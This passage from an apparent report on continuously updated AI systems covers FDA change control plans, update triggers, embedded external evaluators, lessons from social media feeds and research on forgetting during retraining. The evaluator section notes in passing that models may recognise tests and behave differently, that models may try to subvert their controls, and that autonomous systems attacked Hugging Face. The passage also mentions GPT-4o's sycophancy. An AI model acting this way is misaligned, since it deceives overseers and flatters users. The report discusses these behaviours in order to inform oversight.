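Regulators of medical devices have had a similar problem for longer. In the United States, a device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". For software that learns from new scans, this could mean a new application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a range of future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

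A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of doing so. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

A hypothetical program flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans, and the version the FDA cleared finds 92% of bleeds. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals. It must test each new version on 1,000 scans never used for training, including 300 with bleeds confirmed by a panel of radiologists. The new version must find at least 90% of the bleeds and raise a false alarm on no more than 10% of the other scans.

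The spring version detects 279 bleeds (93%) and meets the limit on false alarms, so the manufacturer releases it to hospitals. The summer version detects only 267 (89%), so the manufacturer keeps the spring version in service and looks for the cause. Because every version has to reach the same 90% mark, a series of small declines can't take the program below it. In autumn the manufacturer wants the program to detect skull fractures as well. The plan doesn't cover this, so the manufacturer has to apply again, however well the program detects them.

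General-purpose models lack most of the conditions that make this work. The brain-bleed program has one purpose, while people use ChatGPT for everything from fixing code to coping with a bereavement. Radiologists can confirm whether a scan shows a bleed, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for testing advice. The manufacturer can also describe its next update fairly completely, as the same program trained on more scans. A developer that adds a reward for users' approval knows what it is changing in the training but not everything that will change in the model, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

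Narrower products come closer. Cursor's Tab does one job, so Cursor could commit in advance to acceptable ranges for how often Tab makes suggestions and how often programmers accept them. But Cursor would still have no expert check on whether the suggestions are correct, such as a panel of radiologists provides, and a programmer who accepts a suggestion may be accepting a bug.

A change control plan could also cover part of a general-purpose model's behaviour. A developer might promise to release a routine update only if it scores below a fixed limit on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and to do a full assessment if it scores higher. But somebody must be able to reject the plan. The FDA can refuse a plan with weak tests, whereas no regulator in the EU or the United States approves updates to general-purpose models in advance.

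The AI Act uses the same idea for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider "pre-determined" and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act has no such provision for general-purpose models.

### Three triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall, whose Scorecard measured what developers disclose, propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

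A capability trigger would require a full new safety evaluation when an update moves a model's scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes what it refuses to do, or gives it a dangerous new ability. A drift trigger would require the developer to update the model's documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed collection of prompts change by more than a set amount, even if nobody can tell whether the change is good or bad. A component trigger would require the developer to publicly record, within a fixed time, any change to part of the system layer, such as a system prompt, safety filter, routing rule or reasoning budget.

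In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's answers. Under these rules, the change would have set off the component trigger at once. The resulting public entry would have been enough to help users, because they could have compared its date with their complaints. Shorter answers would probably have set off the drift trigger too. The capability trigger might not have applied, since Anthropic's own tests found no regression before release and only a small one afterwards.

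The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a harder case. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and a standard set of benchmarks might not have included one either. The change in tone would probably have set off the drift trigger, but that trigger only requires the developer to update the documentation. A model could therefore become harmful in a way the safety tests don't measure, and the developer wouldn't have to evaluate it again. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a quick human review of large drift, though Abraham and Bucknall don't propose one.

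They raise a serious objection themselves, that developers may optimise for the reference tests while their models change in other ways. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. It can happen without bad faith. Suppose a developer produces five candidate updates and discards the two that would require a full evaluation. The remaining three may be better, or they may have changed in ways the tests don't cover. If the developer does this all year, it will keep selecting updates that look stable on the test prompts.

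Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but acknowledge that this would reduce the problem, not remove it. But a new set of prompts can't show drift until somebody also runs it on an older version, so secret and rotating tests make it more important to keep old versions available.

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and don't settle how much drift is too much. They also expect developers to resist fixed triggers, which would cost money, expose them to more audits and reduce the flexibility that silent updates give them. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

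The component trigger is the easiest to defend. A developer knows when it edits a system prompt, so the rule needs no threshold and gives developers no test to optimise for. This trigger would also add the most to current law, because SB 53 applies to modified models and it is doubtful whether a new system prompt modifies a model. The rule would have required xAI to record the changes to Grok's instructions that it knew about, but not the old instructions that it restored by accident.

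### Evaluators inside the company

Another approach is to give outsiders continuing access, so that they don't have to wait for the developer to decide that a model has changed enough. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints before launches since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, points to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging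 Face, a site that hosts AI models. It says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which a final checkpoint would be tested.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the broadest access so far for independent evaluators. It said it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" so that evaluators could understand its systems about as well as it does (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

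The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted points. That is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR saw the evidence and had the right to disclose the redactions, which it did.

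OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Its terms are narrower:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
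- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can sample checkpoints from it.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

METR's part is the most relevant to gradual change, because its staff could compare checkpoints from one run to see when a fault first appeared. Others outside OpenAI see only the version it releases. METR can also set its own priorities within the agreed run.

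Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman also promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The GPT-4o case supports her objection, since the employees' warnings about that model were on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved.

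Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce also says its access isn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

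The main limitation of OpenAI's first assessments, for a service that keeps changing, is that they concentrate on models during training and internal use, not on updates to products that people already use. They are also short. Transluce's lasts six weeks, and OpenAI repointed its chat-latest alias about once every 40 days between May and November 2026, so the assessment would cover roughly one such change. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

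## Recommender systems as a precedent

Recommender systems were continuously updated before language models were. Companies that run social media and video feeds have retrained their ranking models on users' behaviour for years. Some update them every minute, while Cursor's loop took about five hours. A user who sees something disturbing in her feed has no version number to report, and the company may not have one either. The history of these feeds is therefore a long record of people trying to find and fix faults in systems without stable versions.

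### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system predicts how a person will react to each item it could show her, then puts the most promising items first. A simple way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Each p is the probability of one reaction, such as a like, and each v is the value the company places on that reaction. In 2018, Facebook valued a like at 1 point and a substantial comment at 30. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a post about a local political dispute, the chances are 5% and 4%. The photo scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5, and the political post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25. The political post appears first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

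A feed like this can change in two ways. The values change when someone at the company decides that, say, comments should matter less. The probabilities come from a trained model, so they change whenever the company retrains it.

Feed models need retraining more urgently than chatbots do. A language model still writes good English months after training, but a feed model that old has no data on a video posted this morning or a user who joined yesterday. People's interests also shift from one minute to the next. Engineers call such changes in the data "concept drift".

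### Inside ByteDance's Monolith

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to keep recommendation models up to date. Such models consist mostly of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users, videos and other items. The rest is an ordinary neural network that combines the embeddings into predictions.

Suppose a user likes a cooking video. One data stream records her action, and another records the information the model had when it chose the video. A program called a joiner matches the two to produce a training example. If she reacts late, for example by buying a product several days after seeing it, the joiner retrieves the model's earlier information from storage. A training server then adjusts the model and sends the updated parameters to the servers that choose her next videos.

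People ignore far more items than they like, so the system throws away many of the ignored examples. If it keeps only one in ten, a video that 1% of viewers like will seem to have a success rate of about 9%. Monolith corrects for this when it makes predictions:

true log odds = model's log odds + ln(share of ignored examples kept)

In this example the model's odds are 1 to 9.9, and the correction restores them to 1 to 99. Cursor's pipeline originally had no similar correction for the invalid tool calls it discarded.

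ByteDance's models are usually several terabytes, too large to copy every minute. But only a small share of users and videos are active in any minute, so Monolith sends just the embeddings that have changed. In one example from the paper, 100,000 changed embeddings take up about 400 megabytes. The neural network changes more slowly, and Monolith updates it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

At noon, users get recommendations from a model that combines embeddings from a minute earlier with a neural network from the night before. Monolith never saves that combination, and a minute later it has changed. The system saves a full copy only once a day, to recover from server failures. Liu and colleagues describe no release gate like the one Cursor used between training and users. They write that new parameters take effect for users immediately.

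Researchers measured the benefit of frequent updates on a public dataset with seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then simulated live training on the last two, once for each of three update intervals. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

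| Time between updates | AUC with live training | AUC without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Shorter intervals helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and going from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. In a week-long A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, live training improved AUC by between 14% and 18% each day. Liu and colleagues don't explain why this gain was so much larger than in the simulation, and the test compared continuous training with batch training, not one interval with another. Their conclusion that the interval should be "as short as possible" therefore goes further than their evidence, although a gain of a few hundredths of a point can be worth a lot of money to a large advertising business.

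### Comparing designs instead of versions

An old copy of a feed model is a poor baseline, because it soon lacks embeddings for much of what people are posting. Companies can instead compare designs, which include the values in the ranking formula, the data the model uses and the code around it. They can run two designs side by side for months while the models in both keep learning from new data.

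The usual comparison is an A/B test that lasts a few days or weeks. This works well for quick, direct effects, such as whether people click more, but it can easily miss effects that are small or take months to appear. It also works badly when the two groups affect each other. If a new ranking formula encourages people to argue, their friends in the other group will see some of the arguments too.

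A holdback group addresses the first two problems. The company withholds one change, or a whole year's changes, from a small share of users and compares those users with everyone else. Suppose it makes 20 changes in a year, and each lowers users' satisfaction by 0.1 points on a 100-point survey. Each A/B test may be too small to detect that, but by the end of the year most users will be about two points below the holdback group. The company will know that something has gone wrong, but to find out which changes are to blame, it has to test them separately or in groups.

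A holdback can also do harm if the change it withholds is a safeguard. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document about a change meant to stop the feed from repeatedly showing people harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld this change from about 10% of its American users, or 15 million people, to measure its effect on engagement (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's internal review stated that the safeguards had not taken effect for him "by design". It also found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

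One case can't show whether the safeguard would have made a difference, but TikTok could use the holdback to find out whether it reduced exposure to such videos across millions of people. According to the reports, the company wanted to measure engagement. Two US senators wrote to TikTok that it had withheld the protection to see whether protecting users would hurt its finances. A company can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which measure of harm will end the experiment early, as medical researchers do.

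New York has alleged in a lawsuit that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that didn't work, in experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes this, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026).

Companies also track outcomes across the whole service, such as the number of comments or the views of posts from accounts that fact-checkers have flagged. These totals can help companies find faults caused by something that nobody thought of as a change, and so never tested. But the totals rarely show the cause, and events outside the service also affect them. An election can increase the amount of false news in a feed even if the ranking stays the same.

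### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage interaction with friends and family. He said that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

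The new point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. These values did not depend on whether a comment was friendly or angry. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected.

By Facebook's main measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved, though people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

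Publishers noticed that divisive material was spreading best. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

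Political parties also adapted. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Some of this evidence has weaknesses. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had reason to complain, and a political party that runs nasty posts may prefer to blame Facebook. The investigation also cites a 43% rise in insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics, but that count covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, and those clashes could easily have caused much of the increase. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But Facebook's own data scientists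 examined the effect and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. Outside data supported this, at least for the content. The tracking company NewsWhip found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019).

An A/B test would have understated the harm from this effect. A party that starts writing angrier posts writes them for everyone, so users in both groups would have seen them. A holdback group would have had the same limitation.

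But measurement had little to do with the delay in fixing the problem. A data scientist proposed limiting the spread of long chains of reshares in April 2019. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced a related part of the formula for posts about politics and health, after early tests showed that this limited false content. When the team proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't want to launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions that the 2018 formula was designed to increase. Facebook announced wider tests of a similar idea in August 2021, three and a half years after the original change.

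The same conflict arose at OpenAI over GPT-4o's flattery, but the public reaction made the fault obvious and the company withdrew the update within days. Facebook's problem grew gradually and never prompted a similar public reaction.

### A ranking fault that lasted about six months

Facebook also had an accidental regression, which became public through a leaked internal report. Facebook "downranks" harmful posts so that fewer people see them, without deleting them. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was distributing posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged, instead of suppressing them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), the engineers could not find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks and then returned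 repeatedly. They fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

During those months, Facebook also failed to downrank probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The report called the incident a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. A spokesman said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, each with a small, temporary rise in its internal metrics. In a statement quoted by TechHQ, he called The Verge's account "vastly overstated". The Jakarta Post (2022) reports his explanation that the bug affected very few views because most posts aren't eligible for downranking.

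Both descriptions can be accurate. "Half of all views" seems to count views that passed through a faulty system, while Meta was counting views of posts that the system should have suppressed. If 1% of posts were eligible for downranking and their views rose by 30%, the extra views would be about 0.3% of all views. On a service with nearly three billion users, that would still be a large number of harmful posts. Meta has not published the figures needed to confirm this.

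Outcome tracking showed a rise in views from flagged accounts, which alerted engineers to a fault that no release test had caught, but they took another five months to find the cause. The bug had been in the code since 2019 and had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so a search through that month's changes would not have found it. As with Claude's sampling fault in August 2025, the date when users were first affected did not reliably indicate when the mistake was made.

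Users had even less chance of diagnosing the problem. A person who saw more false stories in October 2021 could reasonably have blamed her friends or the news. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a large system, but asked "How would we even know?" about accidental faults like this one.

### When a platform changes during a study

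Unannounced changes can also undermine careful research. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, in which a random group of consenting users got a feed with the newest posts first, while the other participants kept the usual algorithm. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

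People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasised that changing the feed had not reduced political polarisation. Many readers took the findings to mean that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation, or at least isn't to blame for division.

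But Facebook's algorithm changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") measures designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to look for the measures' effect. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021, overlapping with the second half of the experiment.

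Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, it would have been about 32% lower without the emergency measures, if they reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24% from 3 November, or for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The average reduction over the whole period would then be about 13%. If we set the chronological share at 100, the algorithmic share averaged 59.1, and without the measures it would have been about 59.1 ÷ 0.87, or 68.

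On these assumptions, the main finding still holds, but it is weaker. The assumptions may be wrong in either direction. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, one by users' record of reported posts and the other by ratings of news sites. Bagchi and colleagues also compared time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so some of the 24% could reflect what was in the news after the election. They note that if election misinformation surged at the same time, the measures could have had a larger effect than they estimated.

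Random assignment still gave a fair comparison between a chronological feed and whatever Facebook was running that autumn. It was a mistake to treat the result as a fact about "the Facebook algorithm" in general. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they did not report the 63 changes. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* had pointed out the overlap when the studies came out. More than a year later, the editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, acknowledged in an editorial that Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

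Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics had registered their plans in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of changing the analysis to suit the results, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the system they were studying. The public still doesn't know the timing and effects of most of the 63 measures. A company could in principle improve its algorithm while researchers are watching and change it back later. Nothing suggests that Meta introduced the emergency measures for this reason, but it withdrew them afterwards, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

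In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers these experiments the best work of their kind, but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate them. He concludes that regulators should require platforms to measure and disclose their own effects, rather than wait for academics to do it. This would give regulators more timely evidence, but it would put the companies in charge of the measurements. The TikTok and Facebook cases suggest that someone else would need to check what the companies chose to measure.

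### Audits without the company's help

Outsiders have several ways to study a feed without its code. One is to create test accounts and program their behaviour, for example to watch every video about dieting to the end and skip the rest. Researchers then record what the feed recommends over the following hours. They can run two accounts that differ in only one respect, or repeat the same script every month to look for changes. But a script only roughly imitates a person, and the platform may detect it.

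In data donation, by contrast, volunteers share their own viewing histories or install software that records their feeds, so researchers see what real people saw. The volunteers may not be typical, though, and their behaviour changes along with the feed. If a volunteer gets more sad videos in March than in February, the reason may be her own viewing rather than a change to the recommender.

Researchers have also experimented on feeds without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 US election campaign, they used an AI-powered browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 American volunteers in real time. Filtering out posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or towards democracy changed how participants felt about that party, The Decoder reports. The effect appeared within days, according to AAAS's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political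 attitudes*. Because the researchers did the reordering themselves, they knew exactly how the two groups' feeds differed, which researchers could not be sure of in the Meta experiments, but they did not learn how X's own ranking was changing at the time.

Researchers can also use one platform as a baseline for another. *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018) tracked engagement with false-news sites on Facebook and Twitter from 2015. Until late 2016, these sites received about 40 engagements on Facebook for every share on Twitter. By the end of the study, the ratio had fallen to about 15 to 1. An election or a big news story would tend to affect both platforms, so the drop suggests that something changed at Facebook itself. The ratio can't show which of Facebook's many changes was responsible, and Twitter was changing too.

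Most of these methods depend on access that companies can withdraw. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less open to researchers, and that Meta had not updated the dataset behind their analysis since 2022.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses some of these problems. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each must assess "systemic risks" every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These include the risks its recommender system creates for public health, elections and children. The company must reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, adds that the company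 must explain its algorithms to regulators and offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The yearly assessment is due whether or not anyone thinks the system is new, like the six-month deadline in the EU's AI code. The extra assessment before critical changes depends on the company's own judgement, as the AI rules on "substantial" changes mostly do. Ordinary retraining can make a feed more harmful without adding any new feature, so it may not trigger this extra assessment. Facebook's ranking fault would not have triggered it either, because nobody meant to introduce the fault.

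Companies have published several rounds of reports, with mixed results. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these documents don't show whether the companies are keeping people safe. Auditors do sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, because Pornhub still refused to verify users' ages across its site.

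TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can measure the wrong thing. TikTok's feed uses "dispersion" models meant to avoid showing a person one video after another on themes such as sadness. The concern is repetition, since each video may comply with TikTok's rules. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated the remaining risk "Medium" based partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number doesn't measure whether users still see several sad videos in a row. TikTok also reported how many people used its safety tools, but not whether the tools worked.

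The European Commission investigated the effect and, on 6 November 2026, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of these "rabbit holes". Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) quotes an official as saying they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". TikTok can still contest the finding.

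The Commission had spent two and a half years building its methods for such investigations, and TikTok's weights must have changed a great deal in that time. The investigation could still succeed because the fault came from the design. Each retrained model will learn to keep people watching as long as the feed rewards it. If the fault had existed in only one week's model, investigators would have had nothing left to examine.

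The Commission announced another preliminary finding on 3 December, about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk in its own annual assessments, but the risk "remained largely unchanged" over the first four, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can also respond before any final decision.

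### How far the comparison holds for language models

The best argument for treating feeds as a precedent is that their operators can find serious faults without comparing saved versions of the weights. Facebook's engineers used view counts to spot the surge in misinformation, and the Commission studied TikTok's recommendations without knowing which model had produced each one. A company that retrains a language model every few hours could likewise run two training designs side by side, keep a holdback group and track what happens to users. Cursor did some of this when it ran A/B tests of Composer and monitored how often the model made edits.

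A feed is much easier to measure than a language model's output. It shows posts that already exist, and many people may see the same post. Once a fact-checker has flagged an account, Facebook can count every view its posts receive. A language model writes a new answer each time, so somebody has to judge each answer or train another model to do it. Facebook could count a 30% rise in views of posts from flagged accounts, but no such count exists for subtly bad legal advice across millions of private conversations.

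Language models also get less useful feedback from their users. A video feed records a signal each time a person watches or skips, perhaps hundreds of times in an evening. A chatbot may get one thumbs-up, or nothing, after an answer about a contract or a medicine, and the user may not discover a mistake in it for months. Programming is a partial exception, because people quickly undo code that doesn't work. Companies that use language models as agents face a further problem, because an agent can delete a file or send an email before the company has any data on the outcome. A feed's mistakes can also do lasting harm, but each one is usually a small part of a long sequence of recommendations.

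The precedent is worst for slow harms, even though feeds had better data on them than AI models do. Facebook's researchers had survey results within months of the 2018 change, but even a partial fix took about two years. TikTok had millions of users with and without a safeguard to compare, but its later risk report relied on figures that couldn't show whether its safeguards worked. At both companies, engagement was easy to measure and directly valuable, while harm was harder to measure and expensive to reduce.

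Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, which requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The TikTok case suggests that auditors should ask OpenAI for more than a count of blocked messages, which would reveal little about a person who becomes more dependent or deluded over weeks of conversations that each comply with the rules. Auditors would need to follow the same users over time, with their consent, and compare them with people who had different safeguards.

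## Controlled experiments on repeated retraining

A feed or chatbot in public use changes in several ways at once, and so do its users, so it is hard to isolate the effect of retraining. In a laboratory, researchers can save a model, train a copy on new data and compare the two. They mostly use open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to retrain dozens of times. Commercial models are much larger. Some of the most detailed public experiments on correcting them come from Anthropic.

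### What a model forgets when it learns

A neural network uses the same weights for all its skills, so training that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers have studied this problem, which they call catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. They often measure it with two numbers: the gain on the trained skill and the average drop on other skills. If a model's arithmetic score rises from 40% to 60% while its average on other tests falls from 70% to 65%, the gain is 20 points and the drop is 5.

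*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to compare the two main kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, here generated by a larger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from rewards for its own answers. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Skill trained | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
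|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative drop means a slight improvement. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B lost less under supervised fine-tuning (6 to 29 points) and almost nothing under RL.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had reported the same pattern a month earlier in *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with different settings, so they could compare copies that had learned a new task equally well. The RL copies kept nearly all of their performance on six older benchmarks. The better the supervised copies learned the new task, the more performance they lost on those benchmarks.

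Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers move from those of the original. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_old(y) × ln( p_old(y) / p_new(y) )

Here y is a possible answer to a question from the new task, and the two p's are the probabilities that the old and new models give it. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that recognises leap years. The old model uses a calendar library 60% of the time, does the arithmetic correctly 30% of the time and makes a mistake 10% of the time. RL rewards both correct methods, so it might change these shares to 66%, 33% and 1%. Supervised training on the work of an engineer who always does the arithmetic might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the distance is about 0.14 for the first and 2.33 for the second.

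RL tends to find the nearer solution because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. In a small image-recognition network, KL distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL distance accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels were closest to the small network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the answers a model learns from seem to matter more than the algorithm.

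*Retaining by Doing* likewise credits on-policy data (the current model's own answers) but reports that the link with KL distance did not always hold. It also found that slightly stale data worked well, as supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each round. Cursor's short training cycle may therefore also protect Composer's older skills, although each of these experiments taught a model only one new task, and only once.

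### Several updates in a row

Researchers tested longer sequences of retraining in 2026, with mixed results. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little. The training combined a large pretrained model, on-policy RL and LoRA (the add-on form of fine-tuning), and removing any one of them made the models much less stable.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, got a worse result with models that read both text and images. They trained the models on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and standard RL still caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that earlier studies made forgetting look milder than it is. One of those studies used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model might have seen similar material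 in pretraining and retained those skills more easily.

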